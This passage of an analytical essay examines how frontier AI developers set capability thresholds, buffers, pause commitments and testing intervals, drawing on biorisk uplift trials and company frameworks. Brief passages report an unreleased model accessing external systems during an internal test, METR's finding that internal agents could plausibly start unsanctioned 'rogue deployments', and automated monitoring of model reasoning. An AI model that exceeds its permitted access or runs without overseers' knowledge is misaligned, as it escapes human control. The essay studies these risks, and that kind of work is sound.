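With a pause, the trigger depends much less on the forecast growth rate. It moves by about 16 points between the lowest and highest rates in the table, compared with 55 without one.

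Pausing also means that a mistake delays the developer instead of exposing the public to a dangerous model. Suppose the developer sets its trigger at 171 and growth then doubles. If work continues, its models can pass 200 after 12.5 months, and the public is exposed for another 12.5 months until the safeguards arrive. If the developer sees that the safeguards won't be ready in time and stops, it loses between 12 and 18 months of progress and nobody is exposed. Likewise, if the developer misjudges the lead time and the safeguards take three years instead of 18 months, the pause lasts three years.

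Forecasting errors therefore cause delay instead of risk, but only if the developer really does pause. A developer that pauses doesn't need to know how long the safeguards will take, and it needs a rate forecast only for the months between one set of test results and the next. The next table gives the worst case for three policies, where "exposure" means time above the threshold without safeguards.

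| Policy | Growth stays at 14 points a year | Growth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at 171, work continues | No exposure | 12.5 months of exposure |
| Trigger at 192, developer pauses | Up to 18 months of delay | 3.5 months of exposure, then 18 months of delay |
| Trigger at 192, developer breaks its promise | 18 months of exposure | 21.5 months of exposure |

The last policy is the worst because the developer justifies starting late by promising to pause, then does not pause when the safeguards aren't ready. If growth has a 50% chance of doubling, the trigger at 192 gives fewer expected months of exposure than the trigger at 171 only if the developer is more than 75% likely to keep its promise. Someone who doubts the promise should ask for the early trigger and treat the pause as a backup.

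There are good reasons to doubt that a developer would keep a commitment to pause. A developer that had paused for 18 months after o1 came out in December 2024 would have returned in June 2026 to compete with Claude Fable 5, which scored 20 points higher. The developer would face that prospect when deciding whether to stop. Its commitment avoids the need for forecasts only to the extent that the developer is willing to fall that far behind.

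### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that capability grows steadily. A developer that set its trigger in early 2024, using the rate of 8 points a year, would have put it at 183. Growth then rose to about 15 points a year, so the safeguards could have arrived nearly 12 months late. Cotra thinks the acceleration at Anthropic could compound as better models speed up the research further, so the rate may more than double. Capability can also jump between two rounds of tests, and a trigger based on an average rate doesn't protect against that.

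A pause stops only the developer that makes it. If a rival reaches 200 a month later without safeguards, the pause has delayed the first developer but left the public in much the same danger. A pause can therefore replace a forecast in protecting the public only if the other leading developers also pause or are far behind. To know whether its pause will do any good, a developer has to forecast its rivals' progress as well as its own. A developer is also most likely to use an escape clause when rivals are close behind and have not paused.

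**A measurable scale.** Epoch AI warns that a score on its index is meaningless by itself and is useful only for comparing models. Scores also shift as new benchmark results come in, so a model that has not changed could move closer to or further from a trigger set at a fixed score.

A general score can hide differences between fields too. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The 6-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of growth at the recent rate. High scores may not carry over to practical work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's top two models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

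The gap between trigger and threshold is also larger than it looks. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model can complete half the time. If that still holds, 29 points is almost six doublings. Suppose the danger began with models that could do 40-hour tasks. A model at the trigger of 171 would manage tasks of about 40 minutes, and testers would have to infer the danger from its performance on those. With a pause, the trigger could be 192, and testers could examine a model that managed tasks of about 13 hours.

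Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such inferences are reliable. A buffer works only if some weaker, measurable ability appears well before the dangerous one. They argue that nothing guarantees this order, and that the two abilities could appear at once.

**Danger only after deployment.** The argument for a pause is strongest where a model can do no harm until the developer releases it. In that case, the developer can test each finished model and hold back any that is dangerous, however fast capability has grown. The developer needs only a good test and a conditional risk forecast, not a forecast of how fast capability will grow. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work for misuse by people, provided nobody steals the model in the meantime.

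They don't think it works for a model with harmful aims of its own, because training the model and using it inside the company could already lead to a loss of control. A test on the finished model would come too late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticises one framework for halting development only once a model has passed the critical threshold, since the model may be dangerous before anyone detects this. The review calls for a credible plan to pause before critical capabilities appear. To write such a plan, a developer has to estimate how far capability could rise between its last reassuring test and the pause.

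## Where the threshold is placed and what that assumes about harm

In the worked model, the threshold *C* was given, but in practice someone has to choose it. That choice is a conditional risk forecast, a judgement that models below *C* are safe enough without the safeguards and that models above it are not. A developer can make this judgement without knowing when a model will reach *C*, but must have a view of what people would do with such a model and how much harm would follow.

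### What the novice threshold assumes

In the notes to his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky gives figures for his weapons threshold. The malicious novice probably has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10%. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic and offers only reference points, such as the estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19.

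Each figure rests on different evidence. Equipment prices and the record of past attackers are evidence for the budget and the time. Karnofsky cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which put great effort and expense into difficult chemical and biological weapons projects that ultimately failed. If a developer assumed a budget of $500,000 instead of $50,000, a weaker model might give the attacker a 10% chance of succeeding, so the threshold would be lower.

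Laboratory trials with novices could in principle measure a success rate, but no experiment can show that the threshold should be 10% rather than 1% or 50%. That choice depends on how many people would attempt an attack. At a 10% success rate, 100 attempts a year would lead to about ten attacks a year, while one attempt a decade would lead to about one attack a century.

Calling a harm "catastrophic" involves a value judgement as well as a forecast, since people have to decide how much harm justifies the cost of the safeguards.

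### From an acceptable risk to a capability

Regulators in some older industries start by setting a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

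In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung draw on these examples from other industries and recommend that AI companies work backwards from a similar limit. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from a capability to the harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. They recommend using the calculation to inform the threshold but not to determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and a company has an incentive to produce low ones.

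Risk tolerances in other industries vary too much to determine where an AI developer should set its threshold. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which the maximum tolerance for events that kill at least 1,000 people, Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe at the time, ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. It tentatively suggests that Anthropic set the threshold for its fourth safety level within that range and the threshold for its third level 100 times lower.

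They also criticised Anthropic's provisional threshold for the fourth level, at which the risk of misuse with AI would roughly equal the risk without it. Estimates of the risk without AI vary between studies, so a company could pick a convenient one. One estimate of the risk of a biological catastrophe was about 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times the most permissive tolerance in the survey.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked in the opposite direction, from a capability to a risk. He considered lone attackers and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. His threshold requires a randomised trial to find that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

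His model combines six quantities:

- how many people of a given type there are;
- what share of them could make the virus;
- what share the authorities or other obstacles would stop;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti estimates that a model past the threshold would raise the number of people able to engineer a virus from about 89,000 to about 980,000. He assumes very few of them would try, about 0.06 per million a year among graduates. The annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. His 90% interval for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.6%.

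Capability tests can help estimate the share of people who could make the virus, but not the share who would try. The risk is proportional to both, so if Righetti's figures for how many people would try are ten times too high, his estimate of the risk is also ten times too high.

Righetti's estimates also show that a strict limit would be hard to enforce. Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the most permissive tolerance in the survey. At Righetti's threshold, AI would add 0.85 percentage points, or 85 times as much. If the added risk is proportional to the share of graduates who gain the skill, the regulator would have to set the threshold at about 0.12 percentage points instead of 10, or one extra graduate in 850. A trial would need roughly 100,000 people in each group to detect a change that small, so nobody could test directly for the capability that matches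 the regulator's limit.

Experts can also attach probabilities to test scores. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve. For each level of difficulty, the experts estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of a cyberattack. The link between score and probability rests entirely on the experts' judgement and covers only the attack they had in mind. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and which tools they connect.

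### The grey zone in biology

Most frameworks define their thresholds in words, which people can interpret differently. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's first framework. The British government has recommended thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

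Better wording would solve only part of the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and nine months later it still did not know whether the models had needed them.

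Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous too. Anthropic did not name the trial, which was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had described six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran that trial from June to August 2025. It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff trained them in safety but not in laboratory technique. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use versions of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that lacked the usual safety filters.

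The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of its members reached almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

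The main result is inconclusive because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if the tasks had been equivalent to making a weapon, the trial, the largest of its kind, could not have shown whether the models had passed Karnofsky's 10% line. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

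The models also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it. Hong and colleagues published their results six months later and warned that the results might not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

Computer-based tests with models from the same period had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

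A developer might conclude that these models had crossed a threshold based on biological knowledge, but could not conclude that they had crossed one based on laboratory success. Karnofsky's threshold refers to producing and releasing a weapon, which neither study measured. To apply either result to that threshold, a developer would have to forecast how far success at a computer or on separate laboratory tasks would carry over to a real attack.

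### What experts expected, and when

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for such conditional forecasts. Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how that probability would change under 13 scenarios about AI's capabilities.

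The median expert first put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

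These answers are hard to reconcile, because a high test score raised the experts' forecast slightly more than the practical ability the test is supposed to warn about did. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests the experts had no firm view of how a test score translates into harm.

The participants' date forecasts were clearly wrong. Most thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, checked this with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025, months after the survey.

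This is good evidence for keeping date forecasts out of a commitment. A company that had promised to act on the test result would have acted in 2025. Scheduling its safeguards for 2030 would have made them about five years late.

The conditional forecasts are harder to check, but a later survey casts some doubt on them. Months after o3 met the condition, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 superforecasters and experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' starting point. The panels and the wording differed, and some of the new participants may not have known about o3's result. But if they had known and shared the earlier panel's reasoning, their median should have been closer to 1.5%.

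Parry and colleagues also asked the new panel to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Even so, the actual results changed forecasts of harm only slightly. Among the 65 participants who answered a second survey, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their estimate.

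If a later trial found a stronger effect, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, the panel's median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. Participants therefore expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk. They could consider the trial relevant and still believe that most of the obstacles to an attack lay outside the laboratory.

### The threshold for automated AI research

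A biological threshold at least refers to a recognisable harm. Faster AI research is not harmful in itself, but it becomes dangerous if new capabilities arrive faster than people can build safeguards against them. The right threshold therefore depends on how fast capabilities and safeguards can each develop. Developers cannot measure this by comparing novices with a control group, and they have no past cases to count.

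Anthropic and OpenAI have defined the threshold partly by the kind of worker AI could replace and partly by how much faster research progresses.

| Threshold | Work that AI could do | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 policy, lower level | All the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Not used |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy, higher level | Not used | Two years of average progress in one year |
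| Anthropic's 2026 policy | The work of top research teams | Twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
| OpenAI's High level | As helpful as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Not used |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Better research than the best human scientists | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months |

Anthropic no longer has a threshold at the level of a junior researcher. Its 2025 and 2026 policies both set a threshold at twice an earlier rate of progress, but they use different periods for comparison. The 2026 policy uses the fastest sustained rate instead of an average, so progress may have to be faster to reach its threshold.

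OpenAI's factor of five implies a very different view of how much acceleration is safe. No trial or accident record can show which factor is right. METR's October estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, which includes a factor of two but is well below five. If both companies applied their factors to the same measure, one could be at its threshold while the other was still far from its own.

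One critic argues that OpenAI's Critical level comes too late. If the "several months" in its speed condition means six, AI research would make as much progress as in two and a half years at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. The critic also thinks the condition is impossible to measure, because it compares the time needed for a "generational" improvement in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has no precise definition of one. Even the rate at which better algorithms make training more efficient, a better-studied trend, is uncertain, with a 95% interval from Epoch AI of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

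The critic proposes that developers halt when a model's time horizon, METR's measure of task length, passes two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher takes, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The critic estimates that the time horizon now doubles about every three and a half months and that developers have roughly two years to prepare.

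This proposal includes a date forecast in the open. Anyone can make a similar forecast for a threshold on a measure that grows at a steady rate:

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present time horizon).

Two years is about seven doublings. If each doubling took seven months instead, the developers would have about four years. The threshold also needs a more exact definition. Two months is about 320 hours for someone who works 40 hours a week, but 1,440 hours if every hour of the day counts. The difference is just over two doublings, which changes the date by more than seven months even at the faster rate.

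Two people can accept the two-month line while disagreeing about when models will reach it, but the date they expect can still affect where they want to put the line. The critic would ideally pause now and proposed a future line because it is more politically acceptable. If the time horizon doubled every month, models would reach that line in only about seven months, and it might be almost as hard to accept as an immediate pause.

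### Arguing about consequences instead of dates

Advocates can accept that a threshold contains a forecast and still argue that consequences are easier to forecast than dates, because people can study many of the consequences now. Before any AI model can give expert advice, Karnofsky's experiment with a human expert in the role of a future model could show whether such advice would make novices dangerous. No similar experiment can show when such a model will exist.

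Evidence may also bring forecasts of consequences closer together. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the range of risk estimates narrowed noticeably once participants had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. Some of that narrowing may have happened only because people move towards the middle of a group when they can see its answers. By contrast, the sceptics and concerned experts in the 2023 project on existential risk barely converged after eight weeks of argument.

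The parties do not need a precise estimate either. Ada and Ben only had to agree that the safeguards would prevent more harm than they cost. Righetti values the added harm from his biological scenario at about $100 billion a year. Even if that were 100 times too high, the harm would be $1 billion a year, five times the $200 million that Ada and Ben's company would spend on safeguards and delay. People can therefore disagree widely about the risk from a threat like this and still support the same threshold.

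However, the consequences of a capability depend partly on when it arrives. The experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies and suppliers of genetic material took precautions. Someone who expects those precautions to be in place by 2030 can't estimate the risk the capability would pose without forecasting whether it will arrive before or after then. Karnofsky replies that it may be prudent to prepare for capabilities that would be dangerous in "the world as it is". A developer can follow that advice without forecasting a date, but it has to revise the threshold as society's defences change.

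The defence is much weaker for automated AI research. The required response may be a long halt that costs far more than $200 million, so a rough estimate of the harm may not be enough to justify it. To estimate the harm, the parties have to forecast how quickly AI would improve once it did the research and whether safeguards could keep up, though they don't have to forecast when this would begin.

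## How often models are tested and how large the buffer is

After setting its thresholds, a developer has to decide how often to test its models and how far below each threshold to act. Both decisions depend on how much a model could improve between tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all defined the test interval as a fixed amount of growth in their first frameworks, but none of them does so now.

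### Effective compute

All three companies measured that growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation used to train a model (its "compute") with improvements in training methods. Because methods improve, the same compute produces a better model than it did a year earlier. Effective compute is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally good model with the old methods. If a company triples its compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

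Developers have to infer effective compute from how well a model performs. In 2023, Anthropic suggested measures such as a model's error when predicting text it has not seen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) proposed a weighted mix of data from relevant fields such as coding and science. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another measure.

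### The first intervals and buffers

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that had just reached the trigger would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue while testers worked. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one round of tests, and its effective compute quadruples before the next. Its effective compute can then grow by another factor of 1.5 before the model reaches the threshold. If a training run uses compute at a steady rate and the test comes due after two months, the testers have one more month to finish.

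This buffer did not include time to build safeguards. Anthropic would pause if they weren't ready, so the calculation omitted this lead time, as does the trigger formula for a developer that pauses.

Three months later, OpenAI chose a shorter interval. In a summary that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, it promised tests at every twofold increase in effective compute during training runs. The company also said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it would forecast how risks would develop, to work out lead times for its safety and security measures.

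Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main training run. It promised an "adequate safety buffer" but gave no number. If both companies had made the same allowance for testing time as Anthropic, Google DeepMind would have needed a ninefold buffer and OpenAI a threefold one. Google DeepMind also planned to forecast the dates when models would reach its critical levels, to inform its preparations.

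To choose a sixfold buffer, Anthropic had to judge how quickly danger grows with effective compute. Yet it wrote in the same document that it was unclear how much more scaling it would take to create a significant risk of catastrophe. It also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training, including the model's chance of reaching the next safety level, but only to inform people such as its executives and board.

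### From numbers to judgement

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and did not replace it with another number. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. Anthropic instead required testers to forecast informally, in every full assessment, how much further training and better techniques would improve a model's results before the next one.

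The same revision kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. A model counted as "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed one after either a fourfold increase or six months of improvements following the main training run. Below that level, Anthropic required no further testing unless the official responsible for the policy asked for it. If a model was just below a threshold, that official could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready.

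By February 2025, Google DeepMind had dropped its numbers and intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capability (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Later versions need another full assessment only if they have improved materially and the improvement could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

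Google DeepMind's current alert thresholds can draw on expert opinion as well as test results. The company may adjust them, or test more often, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is too small. The framework therefore explicitly includes a forecast of the rate of progress, but the company doesn't say what rate it expects or what rate would make it act. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. Anthropic's first policy allowed something similar, but only after a pause, a thorough analysis and a formal change to the policy.

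OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI tests a model during development if its forecasts and threat analysis suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, so the company needs a forecast to decide whether to run the early test.

By December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison covered when or how often to test models. The exceptions were those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. In the passages METR quotes, only Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft give a fixed interval. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold, and may use compute as an indicator of performance. Microsoft runs a first round of tests at least every six months. Anthropic has since dropped its interval based on compute.

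The EU's Code of Practice leaves some of the timing to developers too. Signatories must run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", which they can define by measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. They must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. For their most capable models on the market, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

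### The forecast inside each rule

| Test is due after | Examples | Forecast the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed increase in effective compute | Anthropic 2023 and 2025, OpenAI 2023, Google DeepMind 2024 | How much capability that increase can add |
| A fixed number of months | Anthropic, Naver, Microsoft | How much capability can grow in that time |
| A notable gain in capability | Google DeepMind 2026, OpenAI 2025 | How large a gain could bring a model near the threshold |

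A clear advantage of a compute interval is that tests come more often when progress speeds up. In a footnote to its 2026 policy, Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a ninefold rise in effective compute in a year, and doubled progress with an 81-fold rise. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months at the first rate and a little under four at the second. Ada and Ben could agree to such a rule without agreeing on how fast effective compute will grow.

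At either rate, Anthropic's original three-month interval would usually have triggered a test before the compute rule did, so the rule would have made little difference outside a large training run. It mattered more after Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, because it would have brought the test forward by about two months if the rate of progress had doubled. Anthropic's latest policy no longer has that protection.

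Testing at compute intervals can miss gains in capability, because a model can improve without more compute in its main training run. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, better supporting software made GPT-4 Turbo far better at exploiting memory flaws while its training compute stayed the same. A developer that tested only at multiples of training compute would have had no reason to test again.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind added intervals in months for this reason. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it could not measure the effect of fine-tuning, better prompting and similar improvements more precisely. A calendar interval accounts for progress from any source, but only if the pace stays roughly as expected. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six months of progress is 7 points. If METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is right, the company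 now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in eleven.

A rule that requires testing after notable gains can also cover every source of progress, if the developer looks for it. Google DeepMind checks for material improvements after the later stages of training, using general benchmarks and other evidence. OpenAI lists significant new features and changes in how people can use an existing model as reasons for a new assessment. Both companies compare a new version with the last one they assessed, which should stop many small improvements from adding up unnoticed. But a model could improve at one dangerous task while its general scores hardly change, and the developer would then see no reason for a full test.

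None of these rules deals well with the compute used to run a model. A user can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by running many attempts. Longer runs can become affordable without any change to the model, so nothing need prompt a new test. Testers therefore have to use as much compute as a determined attacker might buy before the next round, which requires forecasting prices and budgets. The EU Code mentions compute at the time of use as a possible trigger point but does not set an amount.

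### Models at work before their release

Many of these rules refer to a model's public release. If staff have already used the model for three months, a first test just before release comes three months late for any danger that arises inside the company. The buffer must also cover those months.

OpenAI has already found problems in this period, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

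Testing a model can itself be dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. A developer therefore needs some safeguards before it tests for the most dangerous capabilities, and it has to forecast what the model might do to choose them.

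OpenAI tested Astra during development. At first it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and 25 days later it concluded that the model had. A buffer should cover this kind of uncertain period. If OpenAI had first tested Astra shortly before release, that period would have come when a delay is hardest to accept.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those months. It assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, independent of public releases. The report concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially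 within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026, so the results could go out of date before the next round.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. If staff start using a model the day after that date, the first regular report to cover it may not appear for about seven months.

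Anthropic has two further rules to shorten this gap. It publishes an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research. The 30 days start from that determination, not from when staff start to use the model. Both deadlines are for publishing, and Anthropic can test its models sooner.

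California's SB 53 also covers internal use. METR quotes a provision that requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A developer must also describe in its framework how it reviews such assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. Neither provision sets how often developers must test their models.

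### Whether frequent, cheap tests make the forecast unnecessary

A defender of if-then commitments can answer that developers should test more often. In the worked model, a developer that pauses at the trigger and tests every six months needs a buffer of about 8 points on the index, or 16 if growth doubles. With weekly tests that take a day, it needs 0.3 points, or 0.6 if growth doubles, so Ada and Ben would have no reason to argue about the growth rate.

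The reply works only if the developer pauses. If it keeps improving its models during the 18 months it needs to build the safeguards, most of the gap between Ada's and Ben's triggers remains, because testing more often does not shorten those 18 months. If Ada expects growth to double and Ben does not, their triggers are about 21 points apart with weekly tests, compared with 29 points with tests every six months.

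Most developers can't run their best tests every week, so they use simpler tests to decide when to run them. Anthropic's first policy allowed testers to start with multiple-choice questions and test more thoroughly only if a model did well. Microsoft and G42 use similar stages, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on tests that the company can run at scale.

This approach can still work despite occasional false alarms. If a weekly test has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, the developer can expect about one a year. If the developer pauses for a month each time to run the full tests, it loses about a month of work a year.

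The approach stops working when nearly every model passes the quick test, as happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests. The developer then learns almost nothing from another pass, and gets new information only as often as it can run the more demanding test. Repeating a quick test doesn't correct its errors either, because a test that fails to measure the dangerous ability will probably miss it each time.

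Good tests take much longer. Active Site's trial with novices took about eight months from start to published results. In that time, the index rises by about 9 points at the recent rate, or 19 if growth doubles. A developer that waits for such evidence before acting again needs a large buffer, and the forecast of the growth rate matters as much as it did with tests every six months.

Anthropic says it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. The change may well have improved the tests, but it also doubled the time in which a model could improve unnoticed. Anthropic could justify the longer interval only if it expected six months of progress after the main training run to be safe.

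OpenAI has since adopted something close to continuous testing for its internal work. According to eWeek, automated systems monitor models' reasoning and use of tools, and OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it monitors. Such monitoring can catch dangerous behaviour within minutes, however fast AI progresses, but it shows only what a model has done. OpenAI still has to test the model's capabilities to learn what a thief or a malicious user could do with it.

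## Capability jumps between tests

A developer that bases its buffer on past growth assumes that its models won't improve much faster before the next tests. Test scores often rise suddenly, for different reasons. Sometimes a model has gained an ability quickly. Sometimes the ability has grown steadily, but a pass-or-fail score stayed near zero until the model could finish whole tasks. And sometimes the model already had the ability, but testers had not found the prompts or tools that bring it out.

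A real jump requires a larger buffer or more frequent tests. To see steady growth early, testers need a score that gives credit for partial success. To find a hidden ability, they have to try harder to get good results from the model, because a user could discover it the day after a test, without any further training.

### The debate over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Some of the early evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The BIG-Bench study proposed two indicators, "linearity" for steady improvement with size and "breakthroughness" for abrupt improvement, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

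Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Models seemed to improve suddenly when a score gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers scored the same answers by how close they were to correct, the improvement was much smoother.

For example, suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes about 1% of attacks. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%.

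By Schaeffer and colleagues' reasoning, a developer that measured success at each step would see this rise coming. It would also have to know which steps matter and how they combine. But the chance of a complete attack would still rise from 1% to 82%, and the danger would rise with it, because an attacker gains little from an attack that fails at step 19. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI got further on most tasks but did not finish more of them. That could be the start of such a rise, or it could be chance.

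### Predicting a score before training

Developers can predict a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting text it has not seen) fairly well from the size of the training run, but predicting its performance on a particular task is harder. One common method predicts loss from computing power, then predicts the task score from loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes such task forecasts as much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss.

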